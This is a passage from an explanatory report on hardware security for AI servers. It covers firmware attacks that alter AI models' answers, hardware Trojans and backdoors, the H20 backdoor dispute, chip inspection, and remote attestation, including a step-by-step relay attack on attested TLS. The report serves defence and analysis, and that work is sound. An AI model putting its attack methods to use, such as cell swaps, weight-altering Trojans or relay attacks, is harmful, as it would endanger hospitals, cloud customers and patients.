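For the attack to work, the attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the management controller or the data processing unit, and certain security settings have to be off. NVIDIA said that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says they depend on how operators configure them. These positions are compatible, because a well-known attack still works on a badly configured server. A patient has no way of knowing how the hospital's cloud provider configured its machines.

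CNN asked two independent hardware security experts to review the findings. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks are essentially the same as other attacks through direct memory access and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology called the method a fairly general attack path on modern infrastructure. Their comments make it likely that the attack works, although a review is weaker evidence than a reproduction. The published account also gives no figures for how often the altered models produced the intended answers.

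Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that looks for tampered firmware in AI data centers, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem. But other evidence supports the claim that these components are vulnerable. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own team found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware and built nine working exploits. NVIDIA also released fixes for its network components in July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026).

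Altered firmware can also stay on a server after the customer who tampered with it has left. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that malicious code in a server's management controller could survive a reinstallation of the operating system and remain when the cloud company passed the server to its next customer. A hospital that rents a freshly installed server may therefore be exposed to an earlier customer's tampering.

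The data processing unit is also supposed to protect the server. NVIDIA promotes its version, BlueField, as a safeguard that keeps working even if an attacker takes over the main computer, because the two are separate. This separation helps against malicious software on the main processor. But if an attacker gains control of the data processing unit itself, software on the main processor may be unable to detect the attack.

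### What attackers are known to have done

The traffic-sign Trojan, the Rowhammer attacks and the chest-pain answer were all demonstrations by researchers. Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* (March 2024) found few reports of successful attacks on GPUs. Its only recent example was a flaw in the software for Arm's Mali GPUs that attackers were exploiting, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

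The clearest evidence of real attacks involves the management controller. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that CISA added a controller flaw to the same list in June 2025, reportedly the first such flaw on it. The flaw, which Eclypsium had disclosed three months earlier, lets an attacker bypass the login remotely and so gain the sort of access the October demonstration requires. The listing shows that somebody exploited the flaw, but not that they changed an AI model.

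No public report confirms that an attacker has altered a working model's answers by any of these methods. The lack of reports is some evidence that crude sabotage hasn't happened, because victims would notice a model that had stopped working. It is much weaker evidence against slightly altered weights or a Trojan that responds only to a secret pattern. Most attackers have easier options, such as stealing a password or changing the model file. Hardware attacks make more sense against a target that has already blocked these.

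### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

Manufacturers can also be accused of building in backdoors themselves. In July 2025, the United States agreed to let NVIDIA resume sales to China of the H20, a GPU designed to comply with American export limits. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and provide documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

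NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer wrote that the company's GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit them too.

The regulator did not publish technical evidence, such as a suspicious circuit or a record of unexplained network traffic. NVIDIA had no simple way to prove its denial, because neither a published design nor ordinary tests would have ruled out a backdoor that waits for a secret signal. Proving that such a backdoor exists is easier, since anyone who knows the signal can demonstrate it. The regulator's failure to do so counts somewhat against its suspicion, but a government might also keep such a discovery secret. Both sides had other interests too, since China wanted to promote its own chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling there.

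U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. To catch smuggling, it would require export-controlled AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. One method is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that responds within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. A slow response is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network traffic may have caused the delay.

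In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs, including their location, and said the software can't shut the chips down. A location check that the buyer knows about is not a hardware Trojan, but if a law made it compulsory, the buyer would be relying on a chip with a function that serves a foreign government. A Chinese company could test whether the function reports the correct location, but would find it much harder to establish that the chip does nothing else.

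## Inspecting a chip and its design

Statements from China's regulator and NVIDIA could not settle their dispute over the H20 chip. Anyone who suspects a hidden function in a chip has to examine its design, its behavior or the finished circuit. Each method has limits. Checking the design can't reveal what a foundry adds later, and checking the finished chip requires a trustworthy design to compare it with.

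### Proving things about a design

Engineers first test a design in simulation. A program imitates the circuit, feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the specification. This catches many mistakes, but only those that the tested inputs reveal. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs per second would need about 585 years to test them all.

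Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead. In a simple adder, each position receives one bit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the position to its right. It produces a sum bit s and a new carry d, and it works correctly if

a + b + c = 2d + s.

A computer can check all eight combinations of a, b and c. Multiplying the equation for each of the 32 positions by its place value and adding the results cancels the carries between positions. The remaining equation shows that the output equals the sum of the two numbers for all 2^64 pairs.

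Engineers can also prove that a design obeys security rules, such as "no program without permission can read this key". These proofs are harder to complete for large designs, because each additional bit of memory can double the number of states the circuit can be in. More fundamentally, a proof covers only the rules somebody wrote down, so a design can obey all of them and still contain a backdoor.

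Hasan and colleagues' simulation of an open-source NVIDIA module shows that the violations a test finds depend on the rules chosen for it. Each request to the module consists of 50 bits: 32 for data, 16 for an address and 2 for the type of request. None of them identifies the sender, so the module had no way to check permissions. The 30 requests that it passed on counted as violations only because the test included a rule about permission. All 30 result from the same missing check, so they are not separate flaws.

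### AI as the inspector

In that case study, an automated workflow based on language models listed what needed protection, matched the module to a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses and wrote the tests. In their survey of such tools, Hasan and colleagues consider test planning one of the most practical near-term uses, because engineers can review a plan before running it.

A rule that an AI model generates for checking a chip design is useful only if it runs correctly and constrains the design. A model could write the rule "if a request arrives, a request has arrived", which every circuit would pass. AI can make verification much cheaper but not complete, because someone still has to notice when an important rule is missing.

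Other programs search a circuit plan for Trojans without being given a rule. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, trained several on 30 small circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection with labelled Trojans. The programs judged each gate, or elementary logic circuit, by five measurements, such as its distance from the circuit's outputs. The published percentages imply these counts for the 11,392 test gates, of which 72 belonged to Trojans:

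| Detector | Trojan gates found | Trojan gates missed | Harmless gates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| support vector machine (older method) | 51 | 21 | 399 |
| XGBoost | 50 | 22 | 54 |
| random forest | 38 | 34 | 27 |

One correctly flagged gate can lead an engineer to the rest of a Trojan, so the 22 missed gates are a smaller problem than the false alarms. At XGBoost's rate, a design with a billion gates would produce about 4.7 million false alarms. The real rate could well be higher, because the random split probably put gates from the same circuits into both the training and the test data.

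An engineer facing so many alarms needs to know the reason for each one. LIME, which explains a prediction by varying its inputs, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the measurements, often disagreed. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Whitten and colleagues see more promise in explanations that use circuit terms or precedents. An explanation might be that many signals converge just before a memory element, as they do in a rare trigger, or that four of the five most similar training gates were Trojans. An engineer can check such a reason against the circuit plan. However, the comparison measured detection, consistency and speed, not whether engineers make better decisions with these explanations.

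### Testing the finished chip

After manufacture, test equipment feeds signals into the chip and compares its outputs with those the design predicts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) explains that this is a poor way to find a Trojan, though a good way to find a broken wire, because testers choose inputs that exercise as many of the design's gates as possible, and a Trojan's gates aren't in the design. Many chips also test themselves when they start, but these self-tests look for only some errors, and an attacker can avoid them or alter the self-test circuit.

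Their example was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as secret keys. The generator produces each number by encrypting an unpredictable 128-bit value under an unpredictable 128-bit key. The Trojan fixes the key and all but n bits of the value, so an attacker who knows the fixed bits has only 2^n possibilities to try instead of 2^128. If n is 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. The results still look random because encryption scrambles its input thoroughly. The altered generator passed both its self-test and a standard set of statistical tests.

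Engineers can also compare a chip's power use, timing or heat with that of a "golden chip", one known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, this typically detects Trojans only down to about a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, a Trojan with several million could go unnoticed. The traffic-sign Trojan enlarged its accelerator by 0.24%, so this method might have detected it, but the same circuit would be a far smaller fraction of a data-center GPU.

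The method also needs a golden chip, a reference chip known to be clean. Engineers usually confirm that a chip is clean by taking it apart and imaging it, which destroys it, so they have to record its readings first.

### Comparing images with the design

A digital chip consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that designers choose from a library. Each performs a simple function, and blank filler cells occupy the gaps. An inspector can use an electron microscope to check whether the foundry put the right cell in each place.

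In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues compared four chips from successive manufacturing generations with their design files. A red team first made ten small changes to each chip's design files so that they no longer matched the chip. It turned four filler cells into logic cells and replaced six logic cells with others. A blue team then milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and used a program to search for the differences.

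| Generation | Cells in the chip | Altered cells found (of 10) | Harmless cells flagged | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 altered cells and wrongly flagged 517 of about 3.4 million. A person could review 517 images in a day or two. Puschner and colleagues traced 161 of the false alarms to dust or debris. The three missed cells were all replacements on the 28 nm chip. Added cells are easier to find than replacements because logic cells contain vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and filler cells don't.

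In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images by comparing via positions. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed, and reduced the false alarms for replacements on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91. On the 65 nm chip, however, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the program misclassified bright specks as vias. An inspector would do best to keep both methods available.

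These results are impressive given how hard the changes were to find, but they depend on the assumptions that the red team chose its changes at random and that the original design was clean.

### Changes that leave the picture the same

An informed attacker would choose replacement cells that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues looked for pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored the difference between their via patterns from 0 (identical) to 1. If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 match, the score is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25. Five pairs in the 28 nm library scored 0, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries.

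Many of the closest pairs were a cell and its logical opposite. An XOR gate, for example, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are the same. Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to add a backdoor to the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version made the check for a program's permissions always succeed, so any program could read protected memory. They simulated the modified design but did not manufacture it. A tester who tried a forbidden operation would discover this backdoor, but a more elaborate backdoor could stay inactive until triggered.

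Designers can address this problem with little overhead by leaving lookalike cell types out of the design. Excluding nine types from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble any of the legitimate cells. A buyer can't make this change to a chip that someone else designed. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common in newer generations. That is plausible because the 28 nm cells were more alike on average than the older ones, but four libraries are limited evidence of a trend.

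Designers can also try to make a layout harder to tamper with. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports on a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams defended 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

In 2013, Becker and colleagues described Trojans that alter a chip's doping without replacing any cells. Manufacturers dope silicon by adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 by connecting its output either to the power supply or to ground. If the foundry uses the wrong type of doping in parts of the inverter, the output stays connected to the supply and cut off from ground, so it is always 1, although every wire is in the right place. Becker and colleagues argued that ordinary imaging could not detect this change and that using a special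 set-up to detect it would be impractical for a large chip.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, disproved the claim that such changes are invisible. They polished a 180 nm test chip down to the contacts just above the silicon and examined it with an electron microscope. The microscope's beam charges the surface, and the charge that remains at each contact depends on the doping beneath it, so differently doped contacts appear lighter or darker. They could distinguish all four combinations of doping.

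Checking a chip's doping requires up to four times the magnification in each direction, and therefore up to 16 times as many images, as inspecting a metal layer. For a small encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates, Sugawara and colleagues estimated 77 images at ordinary magnification, which would become as many as 1,232 at the higher magnification. An inspector who suspects one block can therefore check its doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that checking a whole modern chip this way would be extremely costly.

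### Why an open design is not enough

Publishing a design gives inspectors something to compare a chip with, but it doesn't show that the delivered chip matches. Hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang explains the difficulty in a blog post, *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn't Solve the Trust Problem*. With open-source software, experts can review the code once, and each user's computer can compare the hash of its own copy with that of the reviewed version just before running it. This leaves an attacker little time to change the code between the check and its use.

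A chip has no equivalent of the hash used to check software. The owner can have the chip examined under an electron microscope, but then it no longer works. A laboratory can examine a different chip, or the factory can test the owner's chip months before delivery, but someone could still tamper with the owner's chip before it arrives. Huang mentions couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers as people who could do so. An attacker can also buy a product, alter it and return it to the shop in its original box for resale.

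Outsiders can check an open design for flaws and backdoors that were already in it before manufacture. Comparing images of a chip with its design file can't reveal these, so Huang goes too far in concluding that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware. In a later paper, *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), he says that inspection works best with open designs, because nobody outside the company knows what to look for in a closed chip.

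Huang's remedy in the blog post is to build devices simple enough for their owners to check, from the keyboard to the processor. His Betrusted project is a small device for private messages and passwords. The owner can hold its keyboard up to a light and examine every transistor in its screen with a cheap microscope. For the processor, Huang chose an FPGA and varies where the circuit is placed on it, so someone who tampers with the blank FPGA at the factory can't know which part will later handle the secrets. This is a clever defence for a messaging device, but an FPGA could not compete with a GPU at running a large language model.

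Infrared inspection also narrows the gap between checking a chip and using it, because it works on a chip that is already in a product. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at a wavelength of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometers, so an ordinary digital camera without its infrared filter can photograph the circuit through the back of the chip. Huang's images resolve details down to about a micrometer, enough to count memory blocks and measure their size. A logic gate in a 28 nm chip is only about 0.8 micrometers tall, too small for them to resolve.

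Huang proposes combining infrared images of the chip with a self-test that is hard to fake. The test would mix in data from the chip's normal work, so that a Trojan would need extra memory and circuitry to produce the right answers, ideally enough to show up in the images. He has only roughly estimated how large that circuitry would be, and the method works only if the back of the chip is exposed. X-rays from a particle accelerator can image individual transistors without destroying the chip, but the owner has to send it to one of the few suitable facilities and trust the courier who brings it back.

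Open designs are most useful for small security components. OpenTitan, a project backed by Google and other companies, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open design for a security block inside a larger chip, such as an accelerator. Both can serve as roots of trust. Outsiders can review and formally verify these designs much more easily than a whole GPU, and a correction to either design can benefit every company that uses it.

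OpenTitan's processor core is Ibex, the same core that Dorschel and colleagues subverted by swapping two cells. Its open design would help an inspector only if the swapped cells looked different from those in the design. An accelerator with a Caliptra block still has closed arithmetic units, which could contain a Trojan even if the block has no flaws.

### Manufacturing at home

A government can try to avoid the problem by having its chips made in a domestic factory that it supervises. As early as 2005, an advisory board to the US Department of Defense publicly raised concerns about the military's reliance on chips from abroad. Supervision makes it harder for a foreign government to order a change at the foundry, and it gives investigators access to people and records if something goes wrong.

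Making a chip domestically doesn't show that it is correct. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one employee with access to the design files could swap a few cells without help from the rest of the factory. They recommend signed design files, strict access controls and a log of every change, which would be useful in any country. A chip from an American foundry may also go abroad for packaging, because the United States does very little packaging.

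Bad chips can also enter the supply chain after manufacture. Becker and colleagues cite the American broker VisionTech, which prosecutors charged in 2010 with selling fake chips. Many were destined for critical equipment, including the brakes of high-speed trains and the radar of F-16 fighter jets. These chips were counterfeits, but Trojans could enter the same way. Most countries have no domestically made accelerator available, and a factory in Arizona would still leave a hospital in Brazil dependent on a foreign supplier.

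### From a test chip to an accelerator

Photographing just under one square millimeter of the 28 nm chip in the red team's experiment took 36 hours. At that speed, a single layer of an 800-square-millimeter accelerator would take one microscope about 3.4 years, or a hundred microscopes about 12 days. Newer generations have smaller features and so require more detailed images. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025), a trade magazine, shows that a multi-beam microscope can resolve the lowest metal layer of a 10 nm chip, but the published stitched image covers only about 64 by 50 micrometers. Covering the accelerator would take 250,000 images of that size.

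Someone would also have to check the false alarms. At the 28 nm chip's rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 of them, which would take one person about two years of full-time work at a minute each. A government with a strong reason could pay for all this, but a hospital couldn't.

The cost would be easier to justify if the result applied to every chip, but that depends on the attack. Suppose a cloud company receives 10,000 accelerators and destroys 20 at random to inspect them. Even if the inspection never misses a change, the chance of discovering the attack varies enormously:

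| Altered chips in the shipment | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| all 10,000 | 100% |
| 500 | about 64% |
| 1 | 0.2% |

An attacker who changes the masks, the templates the foundry uses to print the circuit, alters every chip made with them, so inspecting a single chip could be enough to detect the change. If the attacker instead swaps one chip on its way to a particular customer, the sample will almost certainly miss it. Destroying 200 chips for inspection instead of 20 would raise the chance of finding the swapped chip only to 2%. A customer worried about this kind of attack would do better to spend the money on guarding the delivery.

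Checks on the design scale much better, because a proof about one multiplier applies to every copy of it in the design. The manufacturer is best placed to do them, since it has the design and can still correct it. A buyer who wants evidence about the particular accelerator in a server needs something the chip can provide while running.

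## Attestation and what a signed report proves

A hospital can't look inside an accelerator that it rents from a cloud company, but the accelerator can sign a report about its identity, firmware and settings. The hospital then compares the report with the values it expects. This process, called attestation, takes seconds, works over the internet and leaves the chip intact.

### From the factory key to the signed report

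The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, or a secret from which the chip derives one. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. The secret key should never leave the chip.

When the server starts, the first program to run is a small one stored permanently in the hardware. Before it passes control to the next component, it measures that component, which means computing a hash of its code and settings. That component measures the one after it, and so on. The hardware keeps the result in a register, a small piece of storage that software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it by the rule

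new = H(old ‖ measurement),

where ‖ means writing two values one after the other and H is a hash function.

A toy hash illustrates the effect. Every value has two digits, and H joins two values into a four-digit number and returns the remainder after dividing it by 97. The register starts at 00. The firmware's measurement is 41, the original driver's is 27 and the AI program's is 68. An attacker alters the driver, changing its measurement to 28.

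| Component | Register with the original driver | Register with the altered driver |
|---|---|---|
| firmware | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| driver | 4127 → 53 | 4128 → 54 |
| AI program | 5368 → 33 | 5468 → 36 |

The final value changes from 33 to 36 although the firmware and the AI program are the same. The value also depends on the loading order, so loading the AI program before the original driver would give 18 instead of 33. The altered driver can't erase the evidence, because the firmware measured it before it ran.

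With such a weak hash, the attacker could still cheat by adjusting the AI program until its measurement is 65, which brings the final value back to 33. A real 256-bit hash has about 10^77 possible values, which makes this impractical.

Nothing measures the first program, which is therefore the root of trust for the whole chain.

An attacker could also save a good report and send it again after altering the driver. To prevent this, the hospital sends a long random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the report before signing, so an old report contains the wrong number. The server usually adds a log of the individual measurements, since the final value alone shows that something differs but not what. Anyone can recompute the chain from the log and compare the result with the signed value. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes an AI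 service that does this. An altered program can keep its old name there, but its measurements no longer match the approved ones.

### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set out the roles in attestation in a 2023 document called RFC 9334. For a hospital that rents a server, they look like this:

| Role | Task | In this example |
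|---|---|---|
| attester | produces the evidence | the rented server |
| endorser | vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | the chip manufacturer |
| verifier | checks the evidence against endorsements and reference values | a program run by the hospital, the manufacturer or a third company |
| relying party | decides whether to act on the result | the hospital |

One company can hold several roles, and *SoK* (Sardar, Fossati and Frost) criticises the standard as ambiguous about the difference between a role and the party that fills it.

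Reference values are the measurements that approved software should produce. A valid signature proves little if these values are wrong or the verifier skips a check. Two security advisories from August 2026 describe such failures. Edgeless Systems acknowledged that the rules its product Contrast generated did not catch every replaced program. Cocos AI, a system for running AI on protected hardware, could accept a report from an AMD machine even if the field that ties the report to the connection was empty or missing.

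The hospital can forward the evidence to the verifier each time it connects, or the server can get a signed result from the verifier beforehand and present that. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*, notes that forwarding the evidence gives the freshest result but lets the verifier see who is connecting to which server. Presenting a result obtained beforehand is faster and works when the verifier is offline.

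### Attesting the CPU and the GPU together

An AI server typically has a CPU from Intel or AMD and GPUs from NVIDIA, so no single manufacturer's key covers the whole machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how these components work together when a model's owner doesn't want the server's operator to copy the model.

The model arrives encrypted. The CPU starts a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the operator. A program in this virtual machine, the attestation agent, sends the evidence to a key broker outside it. The broker releases the decryption key only if the evidence passes, and the key goes directly into protected memory.

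Good reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the two chips are in the same server, because a dishonest operator could combine a report from one server's CPU with a report from a GPU elsewhere. To prevent this, software inside the protected virtual machine usually requests the GPU's report itself, with a fresh nonce, and sets up an encrypted connection to that same GPU. The CPU's report covers this software, so a customer who has checked that report knows which program examined the GPU. However, a bug in that program would undermine the evidence about both chips.

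According to NVIDIA, this arrangement does not prevent the operator from refusing to run the program or stopping it at any time. It also does not protect against flaws in the application, and applications have to secure their own network connections.

### What a valid report supports

If the signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, the hospital has good evidence that a device holding a particular key reported particular software and settings after the hospital sent its random number.

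Most people want to conclude more from a signed report, for instance that a genuine GPU is running the approved firmware. That also requires assuming that the key is still secret and that the root of trust measured the firmware correctly. The first assumption can fail, since researchers have forged reports on both AMD and Intel systems.

Even when both assumptions hold, a report covers only a few of the things that could be wrong with the server:

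| Problem | Does the report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| driver altered before start-up | yes |
| old firmware with a known flaw | yes, if the reference values exclude it |
| hardware Trojan in the arithmetic units | no |
| multiplier that sometimes gives wrong results | no |
| bug in the approved software | no |
| badly trained model | no |
| program taken over after start-up | usually not |

A Trojan like the one that replaced weights in the traffic-sign experiment doesn't change any measured code, so the report stays the same. ByteDance's defective GPUs could have signed valid reports while corrupting a training run. Attestation of the weight file would confirm that the hospital has the intended model, but that model might still be bad at reading X-rays. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, the compiler was part of the company's approved software, so a report would have matched the reference values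 for the faulty version.

A hardware fault can weaken the security of the report itself. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point to some AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. If software used those numbers to make an encryption key, an attacker might be able to guess the key. The chip would still sign a correct report containing the matching public key, because the firmware copies the public key into the report without interpreting it. Sardar and colleagues don't claim that anyone has broken a particular system this way.

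In a draft for an IETF working group, Mihalcea warns that evidence from the start of a connection can't guarantee the server's state for the rest of it. If the hospital asks for a new report every ten minutes, an attacker who breaks in just after one report has almost ten minutes before the next. If the reports cover only start-up measurements, the next one will match as well. Some systems can add current settings or the hashes of important files to the report, but Mihalcea knows of no system that can guarantee that every change to a running server follows a policy the customer accepts.

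### A genuine report from the wrong machine

The hospital also has to know that the report comes from the machine at the other end of its connection. Web connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which begins with an exchange called the handshake. The two sides agree on encryption keys, and the server normally presents a certificate for its name, such as a website address. Attested TLS adds a report to this exchange.

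*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) proposed a way to tie a signed report to a TLS connection, known as RA-TLS. The server creates a temporary key pair for the connection, includes a fingerprint of the public key in its report and puts the report in the certificate. A customer can then check that the key used in the handshake matches the fingerprint in the report. An attacker who copies only the report to another machine fails this check because that machine has a different key.

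The check doesn't show which machine has the key. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two designs, Intel's version of RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard, and found that both allow *diversion attacks*. The report replaces the ordinary certificate, so the customer never verifies the server's name, and the name isn't among the measurements either. An attacker who controls the network can redirect a connection meant for a data center in Frankfurt to any machine in the world that runs the same software in a trusted execution environment. The report from that machine is genuine and every measurement matches.

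This is harmful mainly because such machines are not equally safe. The attacker could choose one in his own laboratory, whose secrets he has already extracted, and use it to attack customers of many other machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that, under its assumptions, diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine on which physical attacks are feasible.

Sardar then worked with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet on a second problem, the *relay attack*. It requires the attacker to obtain the genuine server's temporary private key first. The attack then goes as follows:

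1. The hospital connects to the attacker's machine and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to the genuine server and gets back a valid report with the nonce and the temporary public key in it.
3. The attacker gives this report to the hospital and uses the stolen private key to complete the handshake.
4. The hospital and the attacker now share the encryption keys for the connection, so the attacker can read everything the hospital sends.

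The researchers examined seven ways to tie a report to a connection during the handshake. Four use a single value: the customer's TLS nonce, a separate nonce for attestation, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and found a relay attack on each. They started from a version of the protocol with the diversion flaw already repaired, so these results concern only relay attacks. Either attack leads the customer to trust a report from a machine that isn't the one it is talking to, or isn't the one it wanted.

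The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found the same weakness in Contrast, in a demonstration project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and in the system behind Meta's Private Processing. In September 2026 they still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. The consortium had archived its project in July. Privasys, another affected company, switched in September to sending the report after the handshake. Cocos AI's developers, Oina and Miladinovic, announced a new design in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. It ties the report to the keys protecting the handshake, which is weaker than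 tying it to the keys that protect the customer's data.

The relay attack exposes a serious design flaw, but an attacker has to break something else before using it. Someone who can steal a key from the server's protected memory may also be able to steal the hospital's data from there, in which case the relay attack adds little. At an IETF SEAT Working Group meeting in March 2026, a participant named Markus Rudy said that a leaked key needn't mean that everything is lost, and gave the example of Diffie-Hellman, a standard method of agreeing on keys. Mihalcea then asked why the analysis considered only a leak of the temporary key, and Sardar replied that this was the case in which his team had found the attack. Rudy's point seems right, because a temporary key might leak through poor random numbers or careless software while the rest of the memory stays safe. A second layer of protection is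 supposed to help in such cases.

### The standards group's response

The IETF set up a working group called SEAT to produce a standard for attested TLS. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires the new protocol to tie evidence to the connection without changing TLS, and commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis. At the March meeting, the chairs decided that the group had to adopt a document on use cases before comparing solutions.

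Mihalcea's draft of July 2026 sets a goal of binding the evidence to the specific connection, citing CVE-2026-33697. To guard against diversion, it separately calls for the evidence to include the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine. The draft also calls for attestation to supplement the ordinary certificate, so that the customer checks both the server's identity and what it is running. It deliberately does not specify how a protocol should achieve these goals, and in September the group still had no finished standard. The older draft that Sardar's team had criticised was withdrawn by its own writers on 23 July.

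Sardar recommends sending the report only after the handshake, when the two sides already share secret keys. He has a stake in this method because he helped write the proposal for it. The method may stop relay attacks, but it isn't complete either. According to the minutes of the March meeting, an earlier formal analysis had shown that when a server sends several reports over one connection, the method alone doesn't guarantee that they all come from the same device. Sardar thought further measurements on the server should provide this guarantee.

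Other proposed remedies don't depend on a future standard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties the report to the current connection and keeps the ordinary certificate as a separate check on the server's identity. With TEE Anchor, an organization signs a statement that a machine belongs to it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses a second security chip to check that a virtual machine is running on a particular provider's hardware. The last two make it harder to pass off a machine in a laboratory as one in a data center, but they depend on the provider to issue honest certificates.

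### Whom the customer still has to trust

In practice, attestation doesn't completely remove the need to trust the cloud company, though that was its original attraction. *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) lists three things customers of a public cloud still rely on the provider for: keeping the service available, identifying the machine and stating where it is. The last is a problem for a hospital whose patient records must by law stay in the country, because a normal report contains no reliable evidence of location.

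The customer also depends heavily on the manufacturer, which puts the key in the chip, issues the certificate and often supplies the reference values for the chip's firmware. If someone at the manufacturer issued a certificate for a key held in an ordinary computer, that computer could sign a report containing any measurements its owner chose, and a verifier would accept it.

The manufacturer may run the verifier as well. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security company CENSUS tested attestation on Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using open-source tools alongside Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. A hospital that used only the two companies' services would be asking each manufacturer to judge reports from its own chips. Running its own verifier would protect the hospital from a dishonest or broken verification service, but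 it would still need the manufacturers' certificates.

The CPU and the GPU come from different manufacturers and both handle the patient's data, so a failure of either company's keys is enough to expose it. A second manufacturer therefore doesn't make the system safer the way a second independent checker would. If each company's keys had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the other's, the chance of at least one failure would be 1.99%.

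Attestation reduces how much a hospital has to trust its cloud company. Without it, the hospital has to trust both the manufacturer, who built the circuits, and the cloud company's administrators, who could replace the software at any time. With attestation, the hospital can check the software that started on the server, but it also has to trust the manufacturer to handle keys and certificates properly. That is a good trade for a hospital worried about a dishonest administrator or a badly configured server.

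A signed report is poor evidence for anyone who suspects the manufacturer. In the dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip, a signed report from the chip would have been of little use to China's regulator, because NVIDIA vouches for the key that signs it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises people who handle highly sensitive data to consider the entire hardware and software supply chain, even when they use attested machines.

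## Trusted execution and its limits

A signed report shows a hospital which software started on a rented server. But the cloud company still operates that server, and on an ordinary machine it could read or change the program's memory after the software starts. A trusted execution environment is meant to keep patient data and the model private and unaltered while the program runs.

### How the hardware keeps the operator out

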